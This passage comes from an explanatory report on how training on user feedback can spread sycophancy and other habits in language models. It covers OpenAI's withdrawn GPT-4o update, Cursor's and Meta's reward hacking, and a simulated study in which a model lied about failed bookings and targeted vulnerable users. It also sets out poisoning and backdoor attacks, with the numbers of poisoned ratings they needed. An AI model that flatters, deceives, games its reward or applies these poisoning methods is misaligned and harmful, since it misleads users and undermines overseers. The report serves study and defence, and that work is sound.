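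KTO's loss uses z₀ as a comparison point, but training does not adjust the weights to reduce z₀. If flattering answers get 55 percent approval and the other style gets 50 percent, the ratings keep favouring flattery however common it becomes. The result therefore depends on when training stops, and 28 percent is not a natural limit for KTO.

The reward scale matters too. If the developer used the thumbs-up rate as the reward, the gap would be 0.05, and with the same β flattery would reach only 8 percent in the first round. The example also assumes that each round uses only new ratings, that people rate both styles equally often, and that their preferences stay the same as flattery becomes more common. Many people might enjoy occasional praise but tire of it in nearly every answer.

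The example gives every flattering answer the same reward, but Shapira and colleagues show that a few very popular answers can matter more than the average. Suppose one flattering answer in ten has a reward of 0.5, the other nine have −0.1, and plain answers have 0. Flattery is then slightly worse on average, at −0.04. But with β = 0.1, the exponential weights the popular tenth so heavily that the odds of flattery still rise about fifteenfold. When β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and the average reward determines whether flattery becomes more or less likely.

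In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and predicted whether a model's agreement with users' false beliefs would increase or decrease. The effect was smaller for questions on which the model was already confident. The multiplication would suggest this, since a higher reward does little to raise the probability of an answer that starts near zero.

### When a new reward outweighs an old one

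Suppose a developer combines two rewards using weights that always add up to 1. A quality reward scores flattering answers 0.10 lower than plain ones, while a thumbs reward scores them 0.20 higher, as before. The original model, which again flatters 5 percent of the time, is the reference, and β is 0.1.

| Weight of thumbs reward | Weight of quality reward | Combined gap for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
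|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.10 | 1.9% |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | +0.05 | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | +0.20 | 28% |

At first, the quality reward keeps flattery below 2 percent. If the developer adds the thumbs reward and gives both equal weight, flattery rises to 8 percent, even though each reward still scores every answer as it did before. The combined reward favours flattery when the thumbs weight is above one third.

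The increase stops there if the original model remains the reference. If each round uses the latest model as the reference instead, the same gap of 0.05 would multiply the odds of a flattering answer by about 1.65 every round. If 5 percent of answers were flattering at the start, about half would be after six rounds. A developer who tested only the first new checkpoint would see a modest change.

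A shift of this kind would fit OpenAI's explanation of its April 2025 update, although the figures here are invented.

### Why the change spreads to other prompts

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them.

Every answer has a gradient, a list of how quickly its log-probability would rise if each weight increased a little. In a model with only two weights, the gradient might be (3, 1) for a warm reply to a business plan, (2, 1) for a warm reply to an essay, and (−1, 3) for a correct answer to a tax question. A small training step to make the warm reply to the business plan more likely might add 0.03 to the first weight and 0.01 to the second.

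The log-probability of the warm business reply then rises by 0.03 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.10, which makes the reply about 10 percent more likely. The log-probability of the warm essay reply rises by 0.03 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.07, although nobody has rated an essay. The log-probability of the tax answer doesn't change, because 0.03 × (−1) + 0.01 × 3 = 0. In general, the more two gradients overlap, the more training on one prompt changes the answer to the other. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of how to stop models from refusing harmless requests, uses the full version of this calculation.

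An answer's opening can add to the effect because a model generates each word based on the words before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work showing that the first piece of text in a reply largely determines whether a model refuses a request. A small increase in openings such as "What a wonderful idea" could similarly make the rest of a reply more flattering, though that study did not test flattery.

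Negative ratings can also affect answers that no one rated. When training makes one answer less likely, others must become more likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the probability tends to go to answers that are already likely. A thumbs-down for a blunt reply may therefore strengthen the model's most common style, even if no user has praised that style.

A reward model can also spread a preference from one topic to another. If it has learned from conversations about business plans that users approve of praise, it may reward praise for essays.

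### Why other feedback may not cancel it

Ratings that have nothing to do with a habit don't necessarily weaken it, even though they make up most of users' feedback. In the two-weight example, a thumbs-up for a correct tax answer changes the weights in the direction (−1, 3), which has no effect on the warm business reply. A thousand such ratings would have no effect either, if the gradients stayed the same. Thumbs-down ratings for warm business replies would reverse the habit, because they change the weights in the opposite direction from thumbs-up ratings for those replies.

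In poisoning experiments by Hillel and colleagues, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. They suggest this is because poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while clean feedback is "largely orthogonal", meaning that it pushes in unrelated directions. Their results do not prove this hypothesis. Ordinary ratings may well affect the same habit as the poisoned ones, for instance when users mark down flattering answers on many subjects.

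*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives theoretical support for part of the explanation. It studied DPO on log-linear models, which score an answer by taking a weighted sum of fixed features, and proved that reversing one preference label changes the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights are. The effects of several reversed labels therefore add up exactly, and an attacker can look for a set of reversals that produces a chosen result. In other models, the effect generally depends on the current weights, so large networks may follow this pattern only approximately.

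### What holds a habit back

A fixed reference is the most direct safeguard against accumulation, because the penalty measures the model's total distance from the original instead of restarting each round. But it holds back improvements as well as bad habits, and it preserves any bad habit the reference already has. If a developer made the 28 percent model the new permanent reference, neutral ratings would return flattery to 28 percent rather than 5. Removing the reference is also risky. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites work in which models without a reference were prone to severe breakdown, and describes compromises that update the reference gradually or at intervals.

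A penalty on flattery can remove the incentive itself. In the first example, subtracting 0.20 from the reward of every flattering answer would close the gap and keep flattery at 5 percent. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents sycophancy from increasing while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to the normal result of training. To apply it, a developer must be able to recognise unwanted agreement. A penalty for agreeing with false statements, for example, would do little about excessive praise for a mediocre poem.

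Developers can also mix ratings from earlier rounds with new ones, a method called replay. If half the ratings came from a period when users approved of both styles equally, the combined approval of flattery would be 52.5 percent. With the original model as the reference, flattery would then reach about 13 percent instead of 28. With the latest model as the reference, replay would only slow the growth, and flattery would reach about 13, 28 and 51 percent over three rounds. Replay can also prolong flattery, since biased ratings that stay in the collection continue to reward it after users have stopped doing so.

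Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested replay and different starting points over four rounds. They looked for overoptimisation, in which a model gets high scores from its reward model without giving answers that people would prefer. Training each reward model on all the ratings collected so far gave much better results than the alternatives. Restarting the assistant from the SFT-only version each round was the most robust approach, but it limited how much the assistant could improve. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

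The assistant in these experiments had only 410 million weights, and a larger reward model stood in for human raters. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method the researchers used. The replayed ratings all came from one simulated rater whose preferences never changed, so the experiments do not show how well replay works when the older ratings share the bias of the new ones.

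## What happened when user feedback shifted models already in use?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o that flattered users and restored an older version that was also prone to flattery. It reported a large improvement only with a new model in August. Cursor found two faults during live training of its coding model Composer and corrected both by changing how it rewarded the model.

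### How the April update passed its tests

OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, using slightly different training recipes, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The company chose the few versions that scored highest for intelligence and safety and tested them on some of its users. A version known internally as HH won this A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

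OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good too, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the facts. Its published rules of behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

The warning came from staff who tried the model by hand. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much. Three employees told the reporters that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's account is milder: some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company released HH because users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

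### Release and withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that HH had also fuelled anger, urged people towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday 28 April, spreading it over a day to keep the service stable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident. Anyone who opened ChatGPT that weekend would have got the updated model by default.

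The new system prompt only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI notes in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

OpenAI promised several changes to how it releases models:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B test looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to the judgment of hands-on testers.
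- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version before its release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The company also planned to give long-term user satisfaction more weight when collecting and using feedback, but it didn't promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### What caused the flattery?

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave a longer, more cautious account, in which the new reward based on thumbs ratings was one of several changes, alongside those to memory and recent data, that had each looked beneficial alone. Its "early assessment" was that together the changes had made the model more sycophantic, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

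Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding: the teams that examined HH concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is plausible, but neither account includes the experiment that would settle the question. OpenAI would have to retrain HH without the thumbs reward, changing nothing else, and compare how often the two versions flatter people.

The thumbs reward is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the previous version was already too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic and annoying. One of these, the March version, came out before OpenAI added the thumbs reward. User feedback may still have played a part in March, as OpenAI said in its first statement that it regularly uses thumbs ratings to shape its models.

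Choosing HH over the other candidates may also have contributed. An A/B test that measured approval and whether users came back daily would tend to favour the most flattering candidate, even if none had been trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. After the rollback, CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether its reporter was a god, and the model answered that no evidence supported this in a literal sense, though one answer is weak evidence of how often a model flatters people.

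The restored version, known as GG, was the March update that Altman's remark covered. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback restores a whole checkpoint, so the company could not keep these gains without the flattery that came with them.

Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) thought targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but fully addressing sycophancy would require larger changes to how companies train models. OpenAI later made such a change for GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and used this score as one of the training rewards.

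On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest version of GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users. These measurements by OpenAI suggest that, three months after the rollback, GPT-4o was still much more flattering than it needed to be. They don't show how much the rollback helped, because OpenAI published no comparable scores for HH or GG.

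Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH cannot account for all the troubling conversations, because OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who thought the chatbot was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The reporters did not match each case to a version of the model, and a count of cases cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the crises or how much its training on feedback contributed.

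### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested and the company brought it back for paying subscribers. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that some users had become attached to the model's people-pleasing style. User reactions can therefore keep a model with a certain habit in use even after the developer has trained a new model to show less of it.

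Other users complained that GPT-5 was cold. OpenAI announced that it would make the model "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question", and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The announcement, as quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, doesn't specify whether the company changed the weights or the system prompt. User feedback changed the model's manner for everyone, but not necessarily through training.

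OpenAI continued to work on the more serious risks. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a 3 October update that reduced inadequate responses to people in emotional distress by 65 to 80 percent. That month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Daily use had also counted in HH's favour, so the company still had a commercial reason to prefer a model that people found agreeable.

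OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1 percent of users chose it on any given day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could use it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, assistants they configured for particular tasks, and developers could still use it through the API.

### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Cursor's two faults were examples of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a better reward without doing what its developer intended. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid call. As Jackson and colleagues explain, Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward that a failed attempt could earn.

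Cursor had discarded examples with broken tool calls, so the model couldn't learn from them directly. But penalties for other failed attempts probably made broken calls more likely, because training never penalized those calls. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. Its account doesn't explain how staff discovered the problem.

The other fault was that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the code it changed, so it could avoid a possible penalty by asking a question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring the rate of edits, which would have fallen steeply without intervention, and modified the reward to stabilise it.

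A similar incentive had worked well in Tab, where showing nothing spared programmers unwanted suggestions. But Composer users have asked for a piece of work, so a model that avoids penalties by not doing it is of little use to them.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in simulations. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a programmer who needs working code will object, which alerts developers to the fault. This argument works best for faults that annoy people. Test users liked HH, so their ratings didn't alert OpenAI to a problem. Cursor hasn't disclosed how many people encountered either fault or for how long.

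### Other models trained on users' reactions

The needless goodbyes in Meta's experiment with hearts were also reward hacking. The moderate version used "bye" in 2.0 percent of its answers, almost three times the baseline rate, but Han and colleagues saw none of the repeated farewells that the aggressive version produced. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, because asking fewer happened to earn a better reward. Composer had learned to ask more questions because, in its training, that happened to earn a better reward.

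Han and colleagues found the problem partly by reading answers, which they considered too slow for large-scale use and likely to miss subtler changes. Giving hearts a lower weight limited the damage. They also suggested rewarding an answer for being likely to receive a heart only if it already had a high helpfulness score, so that a goodbye would be rewarded only where it made sense, but they left this for future work.

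Meta has also trained the models behind its social chat products on user data over a much longer period. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, all descended from Llama 3.1. In seven-day A/B tests between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight newly deployed models increased engagement over a baseline, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. A company can therefore repeatedly push a production model in a direction users respond to, but higher engagement doesn't establish that people were better off. HH had done well on engagement too, and a week is too short to reveal most long-term effects.

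User reactions can also affect answers without changing the language model's weights. GPT-5 launched with a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred. A change in the router could give many people different answers while both models stayed the same.

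### Simulated users who could be manipulated

Companies alter several things at once in production models, so it is rarely clear which change caused which behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reported controlled experiments with simulated users five months before the GPT-4o incident. Testing the models on real people would have been expensive and might have raised ethical problems.

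They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. In each round, the latest model talked to users played by another language model, which also supplied the ratings. The researchers applied KTO to the most positive and most negative conversations, then repeated the process until approval stopped rising. They created four situations:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.
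- In booking chats, users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In political chats, users revealed their opinions through their questions.

When every simulated user could be manipulated into approving bad answers, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant had received poor ratings for mentioning errors, so it learned to claim that bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned whether the user should travel at all. Harmful behaviour showed similar increases in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights.

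The researchers then made the therapy chats more realistic by assuming that only a minority of users would reward harmful encouragement. The text given to the model described this minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent. Even when just 2 percent were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else suitable advice. Treating the groups differently could win approval from both, whereas encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98 percent. The targeting also worked when the text did not say that the susceptible users were gullible.

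All these users talked to a model with the same weights, but it showed the habit only with some of them. The model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test that reported only average satisfaction would probably miss such a problem. Altman has said that a very small percentage of ChatGPT users in fragile mental states could face serious problems. The experiment suggests how average ratings might hide harm to such a group, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o learned to single them out.

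### How far vetoes helped

Williams and colleagues also tested whether another model could prevent the harm by vetoing conversations it considered harmful before they entered training. They used GPT-4o-mini in place of human annotators and gave it a general instruction, a set of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In another variant, they trained on the rejected answers as negative examples. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no variant was best in every situation.

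In the booking chats, vetoes stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings. It learned to discourage people from booking instead, which was harder for the judge to detect as harmful. The judge flagged much of the harm in the therapy and political chats, but the borderline answers it let through were enough to teach the model harmful habits. Human annotators might have caught more of these answers, though the experiment cannot show this.

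Mixing in standard safety data was less effective. Even when that data made up as much as 75 percent of the training examples, the model still learned harmful behaviour in therapy chats. The safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could easily have underestimated the problem.

The simulated ratings may differ greatly from real users' ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their advice chats were unrealistic, because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience. The study therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation in small models from 2024, but it does not show how often real feedback would reward it.

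### Speed, reach and reversibility

OpenAI's rollout took two days and Cursor's cycle takes hours, but how long a fault lasts after release depends largely on how easy it is to notice. HH's tone changed so abruptly that users complained at once. Composer's shift from making edits to asking questions was less dramatic, but Cursor was already tracking the edit rate. OpenAI had no comparable measure for the milder flattery in its March version, which it restored after withdrawing HH.

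A/B tests can limit how many people a fault reaches, but only if the company recognises it in the results. Meta's researchers spotted the excessive goodbyes while comparing three test versions. OpenAI's own staff complained about HH while it was still in testing, but the company released it to everyone because the user data looked better.

OpenAI could remove HH quickly because it still had the previous checkpoint. Removing GPT-4o's remaining flattery took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the other improvements in the same weights. Cursor changed the reward and let training continue, so it could keep its other improvements. Composer's stable edit rate shows that its behaviour had stopped drifting, but the tendency to avoid edits may have remained in the weights.

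## Can a few users plant a behaviour deliberately?

The faults at OpenAI, Cursor and Meta came from ordinary users and badly designed rewards. Someone who wants to change a model on purpose has few ways to do it through a chat window, because the model writes all the answers and the user can only choose the prompts and rate the results. In experiments with small models, a few hundred hostile ratings made the models choose a false statement in most multiple-choice tests. The ratings rarely made a model state an invented fact unprompted, but they did make it write insecure code.

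### Planting a claim with ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues tried to teach a model that an invented animal, the wag, exists. Their attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true sentence and a false one. The attacker gives a thumbs-up whenever the model picks the false sentence, and can give a thumbs-down when it picks the true one.

The choice has to be roughly even. If the model never picked the false sentence, the attacker would have nothing to approve, and if it always did, approval could hardly make the sentence more likely. Training makes the model more likely to give the false sentence in reply to the attacker's prompt, and some of this increase carries over to ordinary questions about wags. Adding an ordinary question to the attacker's prompt increased the carryover.

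The researchers checked that models would comply with such a request. A small Qwen model gave the false sentence 47 percent of the time, and Zephyr-7B-beta included it in 68 percent of its answers. If a company trains on both thumbs-up and thumbs-down, almost every attempt yields a poisoned example, so collecting 200 might take little more than 200 conversations. That is still a lot of ratings for one person, about as many as all the programmers in Nam and colleagues' study gave in nine weeks.

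The main experiment trained Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from a public dataset that Zephyr's developers had already used to train it, so they were unlikely to change the model much and may have interfered with the attack less than fresh ratings from real users would. A script assembled the poisoned examples from prepared sentences and assigned their ratings. Training with KTO took less than an hour on one high-end processor.

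In the multiple-choice test, the researchers gave the model a question and two statements, and recorded which statement it assigned a higher probability. They also planted false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market, and a tendency to write code that doesn't check a website's security certificate. Without that check, an eavesdropper can intercept the connection.

| Planted behaviour | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended answers, after |
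|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | Model kept to its original answers |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Model kept to its original answers |
| Insecure code | 0–3% | 53% | 60% |

The attack on the invented animal reached 65 percent when the attacker added the ordinary question and 51 percent without it. It reached 97 percent when the researchers wrote the answers themselves, as someone with access to the company's training data could. The rating buttons therefore gave the attacker much less control, but still enough for a large effect. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that relied on such tests before a release would probably miss the attack.

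### Where the attack fell short

People usually ask a chatbot open questions, such as what a wag is, rather than giving it two statements to choose from. To test this more realistic case, Hilel and colleagues trained separate models, with three passes over the data instead of one, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. They tried datasets of up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40 percent poisoned, but the models learned neither the invented animal nor the false news.

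In a preliminary run, hostile ratings poisoned 5,000 of the 10,000 examples, and the planted claims appeared in 16 percent of answers. An attacker would need far more than a few accounts to supply half of a large company's feedback.

A model can pick a false statement in a multiple-choice test, where the statement only has to be more likely than one alternative, and still be very unlikely to produce it as a free answer. The statement's initial probability as a free answer is so close to zero that it stays rare even when that probability is multiplied many times.

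Insecure code was easier to plant. The safe and unsafe versions differ by a single setting, and the model had already learned to write both. Hilel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model towards something it already does is easier than introducing a new concept. This result is more worrying for a real service because a programmer may copy working code without noticing the missing check.

The effect was also much weaker with DPO. With the same kind of data, the planted claim reached 11 percent in multiple-choice tests and 5 percent in open-ended answers. The paper describes these effects as comparable to those of KTO, but KTO reached 51 to 65 percent. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the 11 percent is a rate or an increase over the original model.

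Hilel and colleagues (ICLR 2026) call the changes "persistent" and "system-wide" in their abstract. The planted behaviour appeared without the attacker's prompt, so it would reach other users of the same checkpoint. But they tested each model straight after the attack and trained it no further, so their results don't show whether the behaviour would survive the company's next round of training.

The researchers also did not attack a commercial service, though they contacted major providers about the weakness. Even without safeguards, a company might train on only a fraction of the ratings it receives. If it used one in ten, an attacker would need to submit about 2,000 hostile ratings to get 200 into the training data.

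### Number or share?

A popular chatbot may collect millions of ratings, so a few users have little chance of planting a behaviour if they must supply a certain share of the total. The service's size offers no protection if a fixed number of ratings is enough.

In their experiments with false financial news, Hilel and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples, with 240 training runs for each combination. With 2,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the rate of false choices from 27 to 85 percent. With 10,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised it from 32 to 73 percent. The poisoned share of the data was an eleventh rather than a third, but the increase in false choices fell only from 58 to 41 percentage points.

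These figures come from the 2025 version of the paper. The revised version reports the 73 percent for a ratio of one poisoned example to a hundred ordinary ones, which would mean only 100 poisoned examples. The 2025 version gives the full comparison, so the revised version's stronger claim needs confirmation.

The best evidence that the number matters comes from a different kind of attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and tried to make them produce gibberish after the trigger.

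A hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant the behaviour, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, regardless of whether the data included 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service gave similar results. But the attacker in these experiments wrote the answers as well as the prompts, and the models learned to imitate those answers. A user with a rating button can't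 write the model's answers or train it to imitate them directly.

In one set of experiments, the attack also needed more poisoned examples when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples that training processes before each change to the weights. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive changes towards the attacker's goal, and that fifty examples in one batch produce only one. They expect this to matter little in realistic attacks, where the examples would be spread thinly across batches.

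### A second stage of training

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, concluded that the share matters more. Their attacker was a paid annotator who preferred the more harmful of two answers whenever the prompt ended with a secret word. To simulate this, the researchers changed part of a public Anthropic dataset, trained a reward model on it, and used that reward model to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

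The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, it gave the safer answer a higher score in 73 percent of test pairs. With 0.5 percent of the data poisoned, or 212 examples, that fell to about 42 percent when the secret word was present. The reward model was still as accurate as before on ordinary prompts. But the assistant became reliably harmful only when about 5 percent of the data was poisoned, or roughly 2,100 examples.

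The second stage is harder to attack because the assistant writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker no longer chooses which answers get rated. A corrupted reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the assistant produces one, which a safely trained assistant rarely does.

This could also hinder the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. KTO trained directly on the answers the attacker had elicited, whereas a reward model could reward a claim about wags only if the assistant made that claim again during training. In 2025, OpenAI described its thumbs data as a reward signal for reinforcement learning, so the KTO results may overstate the danger to a system trained that way. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer would reuse the attacker's prompts in the second stage. The attack would probably be harder still if the developer used other prompts.

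The researchers base their argument that the share of poisoned data matters, rather than the number of poisoned examples, on one comparison. Two passes over data that was 3 percent poisoned planted a weaker backdoor than one pass over data that was 5 percent poisoned, although the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. But training on the same example twice may have less effect than training on two different ones. The dataset also stayed the same size throughout, so the number and share of poisoned examples always rose together. The experiment shows that a reward model adds protection, but it can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number.

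*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) has the same difficulty, because the attacker also supplied the answers along with the preferences. The researchers added poisoned pairs of answers equal to 1 to 5 percent of the original data, and got a model to mention a chosen person or thing positively or negatively.

### What the other ratings are about

The effect of dilution probably depends on whether the other ratings concern the planted behaviour. Suppose users have given 100,000 ratings to flattering answers, half of them positive. A group that adds 1,000 thumbs-up raises approval to only about 50.5 percent. But 200 thumbs-up for a claim about wags may be the only ratings the company ever receives on wags.

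A result by Yang and colleagues makes this more precise. In their simplified version of DPO, an attacker who reverses existing preference labels to produce a particular model needs at least this many reversals:

minimum number of reversals = G / (2β)

G measures how strongly the clean data and the penalty together pull the model away from the attacker's goal. β is the same setting as before, and each reversal can offset at most 2β of that pull. With β = 0.1 and G = 10, the attacker needs at least 50 reversals. If the company collects twice as many ratings that oppose the attacker's goal, G rises to about 20 and the minimum rises to about 100. If the additional ratings are unrelated to that goal, G stays at 10 and the minimum stays at 50.

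Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 theoretical analysis by Nika and others of attackers who add new preference pairs. In that analysis, the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Souly and colleagues observed a different pattern, but their clean data never contained the trigger, so little in it counteracted the backdoor.

On public leaderboards such as LMArena, all the ratings concern the same thing. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site combines the votes into a ranking. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added dishonest votes to a public collection of about 100,000 real ones. Fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes could raise a model by two or three places, and the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the collection. These votes changed a ranking rather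 than a model's weights, but the results suggest that a large service is better protected against a campaign to make its model more flattering than against one about a subject that nobody else rates.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then trained another copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. The lists contained no German, and the trained copy never answered in German.

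The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on this mixture, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or no name. The longer training did not explain the change, since the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4 percent of the time.

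The effect also occurred without hidden signals from another model. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird from a user called Michael, answered with names that had gone out of use since the 19th century. After this training, at most 10 percent of the model's answers to Michael on other subjects sounded as if they came from that century. When the researchers added to the training data 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, the figure rose to 72 percent.

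Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine two features, the task and the name Michael. Training can then link the German to the task of continuing number lists, which requires a smaller change than linking it to the name. Clean lists show the same task without German, so only the name remains as an explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

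L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q · n₂))

- L is the share of the hidden trait that the trained model shows when the trigger is present.
- n₁ is the number of poisoned examples and n₂ the number of clean ones.
- q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated material to 1 for the same task.
- a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The paper uses a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration.

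With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 3 percent. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 76 percent, but unrelated clean examples don't change it, however many are added. The formula also implies that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, since 100 of them with 100,000 clean examples of the same task give only 6 percent.

The experiments broadly agreed with the formula. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the trait. In a dataset of 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 59 percent when three in ten lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all or none were. However, the formula doesn't explain why a small Gemma model learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones.

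The number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data can therefore both matter, as can the content of the clean data. For each poisoned example, Souly and colleagues always included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, in their fine-tuning data. This provided some contrast between requests with and without the trigger, however much other material they added.

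Clarke and colleagues trained small models to imitate answers, so it is unclear whether ratings can produce the same effect. In most language-model experiments they also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. When they trained all the weights of the Gemma model, it learned to answer in German but usually stopped later in training. If the effect extends to ratings, honest feedback on similar requests could help an attacker hide a behaviour behind a trigger.

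### Limits on accounts

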